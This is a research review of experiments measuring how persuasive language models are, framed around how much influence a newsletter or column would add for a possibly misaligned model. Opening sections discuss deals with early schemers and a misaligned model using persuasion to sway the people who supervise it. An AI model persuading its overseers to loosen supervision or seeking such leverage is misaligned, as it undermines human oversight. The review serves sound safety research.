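# How persuasive language models are, and what a public platform would add to their influence

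## The question and how persuasion is measured

Large language models are computer systems that learn to produce language from very large amounts of text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Since late 2022, researchers have tested whether text written by these models changes people's minds on subjects from immigration policy to conspiracy theories. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that works through a person's own thinking or decision-making and that the person could in principle resist. This definition covers both open argument and manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in a person's judgement. Most experiments do not separate the two, since their questionnaires record how far opinions moved but not how the model moved them.

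These experiments bear on how much influence a model would gain, beyond what its private conversations already give it, if people gave it a newsletter, column or social media account under its own name. General-purpose chatbots together already talk with hundreds of millions of people each week, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

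The channel might be a plain concession, like the newsletter for a retired model that Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes, or it might be part of a bargain. *Making deals with early schemers*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes how such a bargain could work. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, may be too weak to seize control and may expect stronger successors to replace it. Its developers could then offer it compensation for things it would otherwise withhold, such as a demonstration of its own misalignment or honest work on safety research. In Redwood's central example, the payment is a donation to a foundation that would further the model's interests.

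*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* sorts other possible payments by how freely the model could spend them and how much long-term influence they would bring. Payments high on both seem most likely to help a takeover attempt. A newsletter costs little, and there is slight evidence that a hearing can influence a model's behaviour as much as money can. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes an experiment in which Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood and Kyle Fish of Anthropic let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks. Offering it up to $4,000 for causes of its choice changed its behaviour no more than letting it take the objection to Fish directly. Persuasion trials are the natural way to investigate how much influence a public channel would give a model.

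The answer matters more if the model may be misaligned, because nobody could then assume that its essays serve their stated purposes. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that such a system could use persuasion to influence consequential decisions, including the judgements of the people who audit it. A model whose column shifted opinion on how strictly to supervise AI would be lobbying the people who supervise it.

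### How a trial works

Someone who agrees with an essay after reading it may have agreed before reading it. Researchers therefore ask for people's opinions both before and after they see a message. They also need a second group that does everything the same except see the argument, because people's answers drift between two askings, and just thinking about a subject for ten minutes can change them.

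The 2026 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues used the standard design. British participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy stances on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned each participant to a persuader, human or AI, or to a chat with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. The persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. Participants then rated the stance again. The persuasive effect is the difference between the groups' average final ratings, adjusted for participants' initial ratings.

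With enough people, random assignment makes the groups alike in age, politics and stubbornness at the start, so a gap that opens between them afterwards must come from the message. Researchers call the neutral chat an active control. It gives the comparison group the same experience of typing to a chatbot, so only the argument can explain the difference.

A cheaper method is to ask people how persuasive a text seems. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) criticise OpenAI for relying mainly on such ratings when it assessed its o1 model, because perceived persuasiveness rarely tracks actual changes of mind.

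### Points, standard deviations and intervals

In an invented trial about banning cars from a city centre, a thousand people talk with a model that argues for the ban, and another thousand talk with it about gardening. Average agreement with the ban starts at 50 on the 0 to 100 scale in both groups. Afterwards it is 51 in the gardening group and 58 in the other. The effect is 7 points, not 8, because the gardening group also rose by one point without hearing the argument.

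Suppose also that the standard deviation (SD) of individual answers, which measures how widely they scatter around the average, is 25 points. Dividing 7 by 25 gives an effect of 0.28 SD. Expressing effects in SDs helps compare studies that use different scales, such as a 100-point scale and a five-step one.

A different two thousand people would have produced a slightly different figure. The 95% confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95% of many repeated trials. In this example, using only the final ratings, the interval runs from about 4.8 to 9.2 points. With a hundred people in each group, it would run from 0.1 to 13.9 points, and the results would barely distinguish a very large effect from none.

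On a yes-or-no question, "point" has a second meaning, one per cent of people, and the two kinds of point do not convert at a fixed rate. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a conversation about universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone. It moved opinion by 0.36 SD, or about half a step on a five-step scale. When they recast one of their questions as a ballot proposal, the same conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points. A modest average shift in opinion can change many votes if many people start out close to the divide between yes and no.

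### Survey experiments and field experiments

That conversation was a survey experiment, in which researchers paid participants to discuss a subject the researchers had chosen. A field experiment also assigns people at random, but observes them behaving as they ordinarily would. Velez and colleagues ran both kinds in one study. In the field part, people used a chatbot for their own purposes over eight weeks, and it covertly argued against their view of basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Opinion moved by 0.034 SD, with an interval from roughly zero to 0.069. This was about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation.

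Part of the gap arises because 40% of the people assigned to the covert chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income, and the 0.034 SD average includes them. If their views did not change at all, the effect among the remaining 60% is about 0.057 SD. That is still far below 0.36 SD, so missed exposure cannot be the main explanation. A passing remark seems to have much less effect than a whole conversation on the subject. The field part was also not perfectly natural, since participants were paid to hold at least ten conversations a week.

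Experts disagree about how far to discount survey results in general. Chen and colleagues asked twelve academics and campaign practitioners how much of a video's effect in their survey would remain if it ran as a YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip. The median guess was 14%, but the guesses ranged from 1% to 60%, too widely to give a reliable conversion rate. Coppock and Green (2015), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reanalysed experiments that researchers had run in parallel in both settings and found quite strong agreement. However, they measured agreement by rank correlation, which shows that treatments that do well in the laboratory tend to do well outside it. This could be true even if every effect were smaller outside the laboratory.

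The size of the discount presumably depends on how closely the trial resembles the situation it stands for. In *Survey Experiments and the External Validity of Treatments*, Barabas and Jerit argue that a nationally representative sample does not help if a survey experiment's treatment is unlike the political event it imitates. Being paid to talk with a chatbot for 15 minutes is not much like skimming a newsletter.

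Survey experiments can also underestimate persuasion. Velez and colleagues note that participants meet an unfamiliar chatbot once, whereas a real user may have grown to trust one over months and would hear from it repeatedly. Another common worry is that participants say what they think the researchers want to hear. Hackenburg and colleagues' results make this somewhat less of a concern, because they re-contacted people five to ten months later and still found a small effect, which is hard to explain as politeness.

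### Received, then accepted

John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) gives the standard account in political science of why exposure should be treated separately. A message must first reach a person who takes it in, and that person must then accept it. Magazinnik's *Microfoundations of Public Opinion* (2020) sets out the different rules for these two steps as axioms. People who are more engaged with an issue are more likely to receive messages about it, but they are also better able to notice when a message conflicts with their existing leanings, and so to resist it.

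In an invented example, 10 of 100 people who ignore politics hear an argument that goes against their leanings, and 6 of those 10 accept it. Of 100 people who follow politics closely, 90 hear it and 9 accept it. Of 100 people in between, 50 hear it and 20 accept it. The middle group has the most people persuaded, even though those who follow politics closely are more likely to hear the argument and those who ignore politics are more likely to accept it once they hear it.

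The third step in Zaller's model is how people answer survey questions. They average the considerations that come to mind, giving more weight to recent ones. A rating that someone gives a minute after talking with a language model, while its arguments are still fresh, will therefore tend to overstate how persuasive the language model is.

Twenty years later, Zaller (2012), in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out*, still defended this core but conceded that the book had overstated the importance of the opinions it explains. He cites work by Gabriel Lenz showing that voters adopt their leaders' positions on major issues and then give those positions little weight when they vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) similarly reports no correlation between how far a model moved attitudes and how far it moved behaviour, although it found effects of more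 than 10 percentage points on signing real petitions. Effects on attitudes should therefore not be used as a measure of effects on behaviour.

Most trials of language models don't measure whether people would receive the message, because every participant is given it. Chen and colleagues tried to measure this by buying advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered people a dollar to talk with a political chatbot. The advertisements reached 8,253 users, and 73 of them (0.9%) wrote at least two statements to the chatbot.

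### Total influence as a product

Putting the steps together, and adding the passage of time, gives a rough formula:

**total influence = people reached × share who attend × effect per exposure × share of the effect that lasts**

An exposure here is one person encountering one persuasive message. Suppose an excellent essay reaches 1,000 people and half of them read it. If it moves each reader by 10 points on the 0 to 100 scale and 40% of that change lasts, its total lasting effect is 2,000 person-points. Now suppose a dull post reaches a million people and a tenth of them read it. If it moves each reader by half a point and 40% of that change lasts, its total is 20,000 person-points, ten times the essay's, even though its effect on each reader is only one-twentieth as large.

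Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand found this pattern in Facebook posts about COVID-19 vaccines. Posts that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation put people off vaccination more per view than unflagged posts that were factual but sceptical. But the flagged posts had a total effect 46 times smaller, according to Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation*, because they reached far fewer people. More than 50 million users saw a single *Chicago Tribune* article about a doctor who died two weeks after a vaccination. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that the article drew over six times the views of all the flagged posts combined.

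The last factor, the share of the effect that persists, depends on when it is measured. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. In the 2026 trials of Hackenburg and colleagues, an effect of 12.9 points fell to 1.9 by the follow-up five to ten months later. Applying the one-month share to an election a year away will therefore overestimate the remaining effect.

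The formula also has faults that more accurate inputs would not fix. It treats the factors as independent, but the people most willing to subscribe to a model's newsletter may be those who already agree with it and so have the least room to shift further toward its views. It weights everyone equally, though a misaligned model might gain more from persuading a dozen regulators than a million strangers. It also estimates total influence, while the question is how much influence the channel adds. Jones and Bergen raise the possibility that language models add almost nothing, either because the best human messages are already as persuasive or because AI-written arguments on opposite sides cancel out.

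### How the two channels differ

| | Existing conversations | Public channel |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts | The user, usually with a task or question | The model, by publishing; readers decide whether to open it |
| Who chooses the topic | Mostly the user | The model |
| Form | Dialogue: the model answers what the person says | Mostly static messages, the same fixed text however the reader reacts |
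| Fit to the person | Can draw on what the user has revealed | The same for all |
| Openness | Private, apart from any monitoring by the developer | Anyone can read, quote and check it |

A social media account that answers replies falls between the columns, since it holds dialogues in front of an audience.

Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that a conversation persuaded 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model, so a fixed text keeps about two thirds of the effect or slightly more. A model that publishes essays can choose its subject, which the covert chatbot on basic income could not. But publishing also makes a slant easier to detect. A developer, a journalist or a rival can look for a pattern across every essay a model has published, while a slight slant across millions of private chats is visible only to someone with access to the logs.

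## Written messages, 2022 to 2024

The first experiments tested static messages like those in most posts, columns and newsletters, so they resemble a public channel more closely than the later conversational trials do. However, the models they tested are long out of date, and some of their conclusions have not held up.

### Language models against ordinary writers

*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on 4,829 Americans from November and December 2022, around ChatGPT's release. The researchers preregistered all three, publishing their questions and planned analyses in advance so that they could not pick a flattering analysis afterwards.

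Participants rated their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message of about 200 words and rated the policy again. Some read a message by OpenAI's GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Others read one by a lay person. In the first experiment, the lay writers got the same instructions as the model and competed for a $100 prize for the most persuasive text. Another group read a model's message that a different participant had picked as the best of five. The control group read about something unrelated, such as the history of skiing. The third experiment used only model messages and the control text. The effects below are in points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

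| Policy | Model's message | Lay person's message | Model's message, picked by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public smoking ban | 3.62 (1.92 to 5.32) | 3.36 (1.67 to 5.05) | 5.04 (3.26 to 6.82) |
| Assault weapons ban | 1.81 (0.69 to 2.93) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.47) | 2.35 (1.23 to 3.46) |
| Carbon tax, child tax credit, parental leave and voter registration, pooled | 3.15 (2.31 to 3.99) | – | – |

Models and lay writers did about equally well. The model's messages did better by 0.26 points on the smoking ban, and the human messages did better by 0.52 points on assault weapons, but both intervals included zero. The intervals rule out a large gap but not one of about a point. Having a person choose among five drafts added an estimated 0.94 points across the two experiments, though the interval just includes zero. If that gain is real, a model with a newsletter could get it with little extra effort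 by drafting each essay several times and letting an editor choose.

People who already leaned towards a policy moved further when they read a model's message. Someone who began 40 points more favourable moved about 2 points more. Subscribers who broadly agree with a model's newsletter might therefore be easier to persuade than we would expect, given how little room they have to shift. The finding came from an exploratory analysis, though, and Bai and colleagues found no such pattern for the human-written messages.

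In the second experiment, about 94% of people who read a model's message thought a person had written it. Compared with readers of the human messages, they rated the author as better informed, more logical and less angry, but less inclined to tell stories. Readers of a column under a model's own name would know that a model wrote it, so the table may somewhat overstate the effects of such a column.

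Clarity may explain part of the models' success. In *AI model GPT-3 (dis)informs us better than humans*, Spitale, Biller-Andorno and Germani (2023) showed 697 people a mix of real tweets and tweets by GPT-3 on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and the flat Earth, and asked which were accurate. Participants recognised 84% of GPT-3's true tweets as true, against 72% of true tweets by Twitter users. They mistook 11% of GPT-3's false tweets for true ones, against 8% of false tweets by Twitter users. They took about six seconds less to judge a tweet by GPT-3, and they could not tell which tweets it had written.

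The human tweets were a random sample, and tweets from a health agency might have been as clear as GPT-3's. Spitale and colleagues measured whether people classified a statement correctly, not whether it changed their minds. Still, a model that explains technical subjects clearly and truthfully might earn trust that makes its later arguments more effective.

### GPT-4 against political consultants

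Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, used data from late 2023 to test GPT-4 against political consultants, a harder test than lay people recruited online. Eight American consultants wrote 18 messages of under 200 words, and GPT-4 wrote messages of about the same length. The messages argued for or against three statements: that vaccine mandates are a good response to pandemics, that US elections are rigged, and that deportations are a good solution to illegal immigration. The 4,955 participants, about half Democrats and half Republicans, read one message on each subject, except for a control group that read none.

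GPT-4 beat the consultants by 3.0 points when arguing for the statements and by 2.4 when arguing against them. Most of this lead came from right-leaning positions. GPT-4 led by 6.3 points when arguing against vaccine mandates, 4.1 when arguing that elections are rigged, and 3.4 when arguing for deportations. The deportation result is not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. On the left-leaning positions, no difference was larger than 1.5 points and none was statistically significant.

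All eight consultants were Democrats. Their right-leaning messages were about as long as their left-leaning ones, so they did not obviously put in less effort, but they may have been worse at arguing for things they did not believe. A model with a column would presumably argue for its own positions, so the better comparison is with consultants writing for their own side, and GPT-4 only matched them. Even this comparison may overstate how persuasive GPT-4 is relative to consultants, since they often work in groups, may spend weeks on a message and may be more used to writing slogans or speeches than paragraphs of 8 to 12 sentences.

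The researchers also told GPT-4 to write in the language of a Democrat or a Republican. Matching the reader's own party did not clearly make the messages more persuasive. Compared with ordinary GPT-4 messages, matched messages had an effect about 1.2 points larger when they argued for the statements and about 1.3 points smaller when they argued against them, and neither difference was statistically significant. This may be partly because participants identified the intended party only 46% of the time.

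By this time readers had become more suspicious of what they read, but no better at detecting AI. More than 22% of participants thought the messages they had read were AI-written, and so did 25% of those who had read only the consultants' messages.

### Whether larger models would persuade more

In April 2024 Anthropic published a study of how persuasive five of its models were, from Claude Instant 1.2 to Claude 3 Opus, with 3,832 participants. It chose 28 subjects on which few people have firm views, such as ethical guidelines for space exploration, and wrote opposing claims about each. Participants rated their agreement with a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour and rated it again. Lay people wrote three of the arguments for each claim, and the models wrote the rest under four different prompts.

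Each new generation of models was more persuasive than the last. The human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant. The most effective prompt let the models invent facts and sources, which would be riskier in a public column.

Anthropic's study had a weaker design than that of Bai and colleagues. Its control group read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and barely changed their ratings, so inattention or random answering is unlikely to have produced the main results. But this control doesn't rule out that participants changed their ratings to please the researchers. Someone with no settled view on space exploration might do so, though hardly anyone would about the freezing point of water. Anthropic acknowledges that some participants may have felt such pressure. Only three people rated each claim-argument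 pair, and most participants changed their rating by one point or not at all.

The models differed in training as well as size, so the trend could not show which mattered. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of size in *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. They took 22 models that anyone can download, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns in training), and trained them all on the same 10,000 examples of following instructions. They then added GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, whose sizes are secret but which they assumed had at least 300 billion parameters. The 24 models wrote 720 messages on ten US policy issues, and 25,982 American adults read one message or, in the control group, none.

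A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.77 points. The effect grew by 1.26 points for each 2.7-fold increase in the number of parameters. Growing from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters therefore added about 2.9 points, and so did growing from 10 billion to 100 billion, although the second step requires ten times as many extra parameters. No model was significantly more persuasive than the human-written benchmark messages.

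Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that a ceiling was near. Their conclusion depends on evidence other than the logarithmic curve, which has no ceiling and keeps adding 2.9 points for every tenfold increase in model size. For example, Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, which has only 7 billion parameters. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), also tested several other curves. The best-fitting one levels off, and predicts that a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than one point more persuasive than one with 300 billion. But a power law, which fitted only somewhat worse, would allow future models to gain as much as 5 points. The researchers could not tell from their data which curve holds far beyond the model sizes they tested.

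The researchers attributed the flattening to what they called task completion. They checked whether each message was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the correct side, and gave each model an average score out of 3. Models that scored 2 or less had no persuasive effect on average, and persuasiveness rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3. Once the researchers adjusted for this score, model size was no longer a statistically significant predictor of persuasiveness. Message length, reading difficulty and the amount of moral or emotional language did not predict it either. On this account, small models persuaded less because they often rambled or argued for the wrong side. The largest models already had perfect scores, so making them larger could not help in this way.

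This explanation is plausible at the bottom of the range but less certain at the top. A test that all good models pass cannot detect differences among those models, such as a better choice of evidence. Anthropic's results also fit the explanation poorly, because Claude 2 presumably wrote coherent text and stayed on topic, yet Claude 3 Opus outscored it. Newer training may have improved something that the three checks don't measure, or the difference may be noise from Anthropic's less controlled trial. Hackenburg and colleagues say the inference "should be held lightly" because they did not assign task completion at random.

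The effects also varied widely by subject around the average of 5.77 points. The researchers chose issues on which earlier work had shown that people could be persuaded. Even among these, messages about privatising veterans' healthcare had much larger effects than messages about affirmative action, on which many Americans have long had firm opinions. Opinions on rules for supervising AI are probably less firm, like those on veterans' healthcare, so a misaligned model's essays on the subject could be relatively persuasive.

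Hackenburg and colleagues predicted a ceiling of roughly 12 points, but only for single messages from models not trained to persuade, and they warned that such training might raise it. Researchers later trained models for persuasion, and by 2026 models were more persuasive than expert humans in dialogue. A newsletter wouldn't get the gains from conversation, but it could still benefit from better training.

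### The view in early 2024

Huang and Wang (2023), in *Is artificial intelligence more persuasive than humans?*, pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants and found that AI agents were as persuasive as humans overall, though they had less effect on what people said they intended to do. Most of these agents were not modern language models. A summary by CityU, Huang's university in Hong Kong, lists smart speakers, robot journalists, virtual influencers, recommendation systems, content moderators and AI doctors among them. The analysis appeared in August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT, which was too early to include many experiments on modern language models. It is therefore better evidence of how people respond to a machine in a human role than of how well a language model argues. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large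 language models*, later found seven eligible studies that compared language models with people, and these also showed no overall difference in persuasiveness.

By early 2024, the common view was that language models wrote about as persuasively as people. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey from November 2024, still reports this as the most frequent finding. The models' advantage was their low cost. Bai and colleagues stress that anyone could now produce political messages "quickly, cheaply, and at massive scale", and the scaling experiment suggested that even a small, freely available model would be enough.

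Text that is inexpensive to generate is most useful to someone who needs a lot of it, such as the operator of thousands of fake accounts. It helps a single newsletter much less, because a newsletter needs only one good essay at a time and still has to compete for readers. Based on the evidence available in 2024, a model's column would have changed each reader's views about as much as a competent human's, so it would have needed an unusually large readership to have unusual influence.

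## Dialogue and personal data, 2024 to 2026

In a private conversation, a chatbot can adapt its arguments to what a person has revealed, such as their job, their politics or their reasons for disliking a policy. A public channel such as a newsletter gives every reader the same text, so it lacks whatever persuasiveness this personalisation would add.

Most trials have tested demographic targeting, in which a model uses facts such as age and party to guess which arguments will appeal to someone. A model can also respond to the reasons a person has given for a belief, which takes no guessing and seems to matter more for persuasion.

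### GPT-4 as a debating opponent

For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate online against either GPT-4 or another participant between December 2023 and April 2024. In half of the debates of each kind, the opponent received six facts about the person: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The topics were in three groups, based on how strongly people tend to feel about them. This 2 × 2 × 3 design gave 12 conditions, with 50 debates in each.

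Participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with a proposition, for example that students should have to wear school uniforms. They then learned which side they had to argue, regardless of their own view, and spent ten minutes on an opening, a rebuttal and a conclusion before rating the proposition again. The prompt limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage. When GPT-4 had the personal data, the prompt also told it to use them to choose persuasive arguments. The study measured how far people moved towards their opponent's side. The table compares each kind of opponent with a human who had no personal data.

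| Opponent | Change in the odds of higher agreement with the opponent | 95% confidence interval | Share of untied comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% | 46% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% | 55% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% | 64.4% |

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 40% of people who debate a human end with a rating of 4 or 5 for the opponent's side, the odds of such a rating are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Debating GPT-4 with personal data instead would raise those odds by 81.2%, to 1.21, which means 55% of people would end with a 4 or 5, or 15 more in every hundred.

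The 64.4% figure expresses the same result as a probability. Suppose two people start with the same opinion, and one debates GPT-4 with access to personal data while the other debates a human without it. When their final ratings differ, the person who debated GPT-4 agrees more with their opponent 64.4% of the time. If the opponents were equally persuasive, the figure would be 50%. It is not the share of participants whose minds GPT-4 changed. Salvi and colleagues report it only for GPT-4 with personal data, but the same conversion from odds gives the other two figures in the column.

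Both numbers compare a model that had personal data with a human who did not, so neither isolates the effect of the data. Without the data, GPT-4 was not significantly more persuasive than a human. GPT-4's odds were about 49% higher with the data than without it (1.812 divided by 1.219). This comparison involves only about 150 people on each side and narrowly passed the usual test of statistical significance (P = 0.04). Small trials that narrowly pass this test tend to overestimate effects, because a smaller estimate would have failed.

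The trial also had no group that skipped the debate, so its results can be used to compare the opponents but not to tell how far each one moved people. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to end up more convinced of the side they had argued. Some of the model's advantage may therefore come from keeping participants from being persuaded by their own arguments. On the topics with the strongest opinions, the model's lead over a human opponent was not statistically significant.

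How GPT-4 used the data is unclear. Its writing style was much the same with and without this information, but Salvi and colleagues suspect that the data changed which issues it raised. Human opponents may have gained nothing from the data because they had little time to absorb it.

About three quarters of the participants who debated GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. Adjusting for what participants believed about their opponent reduced the 81.2% figure only to 70.2%. This is mildly encouraging for a column that a model publishes under its own name, though nobody told participants beforehand whether their opponent was a person or an AI.

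### Trials with larger samples

In May 2024, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*) ran two experiments, one on immigration and one on how schools handle controversial subjects, with 3,681 Americans. GPT-4 argued against each person's existing view. One group read a generic message, and another read a message tailored to a profile of the reader. The profile was longer than the one Salvi's team used and included religion, income, occupation, home city and ideology. Two more groups had six-turn conversations with GPT-4, which also had their profiles. The control groups read or chatted about board games.

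The generic message, the targeted message and the conversation in which GPT-4 argued directly moved attitudes by similar amounts. Across the treatments, the effects were about 2.5 to 4 points on a 0 to 100 scale. In the other conversation, GPT-4 used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out people's own doubts, and offered no new arguments. This was often the least effective treatment, and on immigration it had no significant effect.

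These experiments come close to comparing a private conversation with a public channel. A model that had a person's profile and could reply to them was no more persuasive than a single generic message. However, Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. If the generic message moved people by 3 points, personalisation could have increased that effect by a third and the researchers might have missed it.

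The conversations also lasted a few minutes at most. In the 2025 trials by Hackenburg and colleagues, where conversation was clearly more persuasive than a static message, people talked with the model for nine minutes on average. A newsletter might therefore be as persuasive as a brief conversation about politics but less persuasive than a longer one.

With 76,977 British participants, Hackenburg and colleagues had a large enough sample to detect small gains from personal data. They tried three methods:

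- They added the participant's initial rating, and the participant's written explanation of it, to the model's instructions.
- They trained models on earlier conversations together with participants' ratings, explanations and nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party.
- They used the same information to train a second model that predicted which of several possible replies would persuade the person most, and sent that reply.

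With the methods pooled, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), about 5% of the 8.5-point effect of conversations without it. No method added more than one point in any experiment.

This is the most precise estimate available, but it measures something narrower than how much a newsletter loses. The comparison group also had a conversation, so they could tell the model what they thought. Giving the model participants' written explanations in advance may have added little because much of the content would have come up within a few turns anyway. The result shows that a profile adds little to a conversation, but it does not show whether a profile improves a fixed text. Argyle's team tested that and found no clear gain. They also report that Kobi Hackenburg and Helen Margetts found little benefit in 2024 when they used a language model to write targeted political messages.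 In a later covert experiment on the Reddit forum r/changemyview, personalised and generic comments did about equally well.

### Why some studies found larger gains

In another 2024 study, Matz and colleagues ran four experiments with 1,788 people, on subjects such as exercise and charitable donations. Personalised messages from ChatGPT influenced people significantly more than generic ones, according to *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026). Also in 2024, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky found that AI-generated political advertisements worked better when they matched a person's personality, though *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) describes the effects on individuals as small.

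One difference is what the researchers measured. Matz's team asked how persuasive or effective the messages seemed, as well as how much people would pay or donate (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, *Tailored to you*, 2026). People may well rate a message highly because it seems written for them, even if it does little to change their minds. Impressions of a chatbot can also mislead. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments that varied the emotional language and apparent personality of chatbots that talked with people about charitable giving. This changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic it seemed, but did not consistently change what they gave.

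*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals that were generic, correctly personalised or personalised for the wrong kind of person. The wrongly personalised appeals consistently did worst. Correctly personalised appeals raised more than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. A trial that compares only correctly and wrongly personalised messages could therefore show a large gap even if correct personalisation were no better than a generic message. A wrong guess about the reader can also make a targeted message less persuasive than a generic one, a risk that a newsletter avoids.

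Sample size probably explains some of the rest. Matz's four experiments averaged fewer than 450 people, and Salvi's comparison of the two versions of GPT-4 had about 300. If the true gain is around 5% of the effect, trials of this size will usually fail to detect it, and any statistically significant estimates will be too large.

The studies also used different data, so they do not strictly contradict each other. Matz's and Simchon's teams used personality data, whereas the large trials with small or null results mostly used demographics and political views. Argyle and colleagues acknowledge that information that is harder to obtain might have helped more. Salvi and colleagues expect that personality traits or moral values would have made GPT-4 more persuasive than the six facts they used.

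### Several days with a chatbot that remembers

A chatbot that someone has used for months could have much richer information about them than a survey provides. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested richer data over a longer period, in a study of relationship advice that did not measure political persuasion. For five days, 992 people talked with a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier sessions, the second group's received a profile drawn from a long questionnaire about personality, life events and hobbies, and the third group's received no personal information.

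People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make them feel closer to the chatbot or accept more of its impossible suggestions in a test of over-reliance. People whose chatbot had summaries accepted somewhat more of its plausible suggestions (0.17 SD), but this result came from an exploratory analysis that did not correct for the number of outcomes tested.

After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined than the third group to take the chatbot's advice, by 0.35 SD with summaries and 0.41 SD with a profile. The chatbot that relied on summaries did not have any yet, so personal data cannot explain its lower score. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the instructions on how to personalise, which only the two personalised chatbots had. By the last session the gap had narrowed considerably.

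In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and found it more competent and useful. A newsletter also reaches its subscribers repeatedly, so it might build some of this familiarity without personal data. But reading a column is much less intimate than discussing a strained friendship every day, and the experiment had no group that only read.

The researchers designed the trial to detect effects of about 0.3 SD. The gain of 0.43 points in the large political trials is less than 0.02 SD on a 0 to 100 scale where answers have an SD of 25 points. The trial is evidence against a large benefit from memory over five days, but it could have missed a small one. Nobody has yet run a comparable test of political persuasion over months.

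On balance, the evidence suggests that knowing facts about a person makes a model slightly more persuasive. *Sensed but Not Told* reaches much the same conclusion, noting that large studies find personalization adds little over strong generic prompts. If the 5% estimate carries over to written text, a newsletter that moves its readers by 6 points would move them by about 6.3 points with a profile of each reader. A newsletter without profiles could easily make up that difference with a few hundred extra subscribers.

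### Answering a person's own reasons

In conversation, a model can learn a person's reasons for a belief as well as their profile. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to describe it in their own words and explain what had convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons. Among 2,190 believers, belief fell by about 20%, and the effect remained two months later. It appeared across many theories and even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

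Demographic targeting could not have done this, because two people of the same age, sex and party can believe that NASA faked the moon landings for different reasons, and a rebuttal of one person's evidence may not address the other's. The model needs the person's own account of the evidence and a good answer to it.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the trial with parts of the treatment changed or removed. In their first experiment, with 1,290 people, the standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points on a 0 to 100 scale. When they told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, belief fell by only 3.8 points. Neither warning people that the AI would try to change their minds nor presenting the conversation as a debate detectably weakened the effect. However, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, more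 than half the full effect.

The second experiment, with 903 people and the newer model GPT-5.2, tested how much of the effect came from the back-and-forth and how much from answering a person's own reasons. Some participants had the usual conversation, some received a single message answering the reasons they had given, and a control group chatted about something unrelated. Relative to the control group, the conversation lowered belief by 13.1 points and the single message by 10.3. The single message had about 79% of the conversation's effect, with an interval from 58% to 101%. Once the model had the person's reasons, going back and forth added only a little or a moderate amount.

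These effects look even larger in SDs than in points. *Just the Facts* reports 0.88 SD for the conversation in the second experiment, more than twice the 0.36 SD that Velez and colleagues found for basic income. But only people who rated their theory at 50 or above could take part, so initial answers were bunched in the upper half of the scale and had a small SD. With an SD of 25, the same 13.1-point effect would be about 0.5 SD. Conspiracy theories may also be easier to argue against than political opinions, because they often depend on factual claims that a well-informed opponent can refute.

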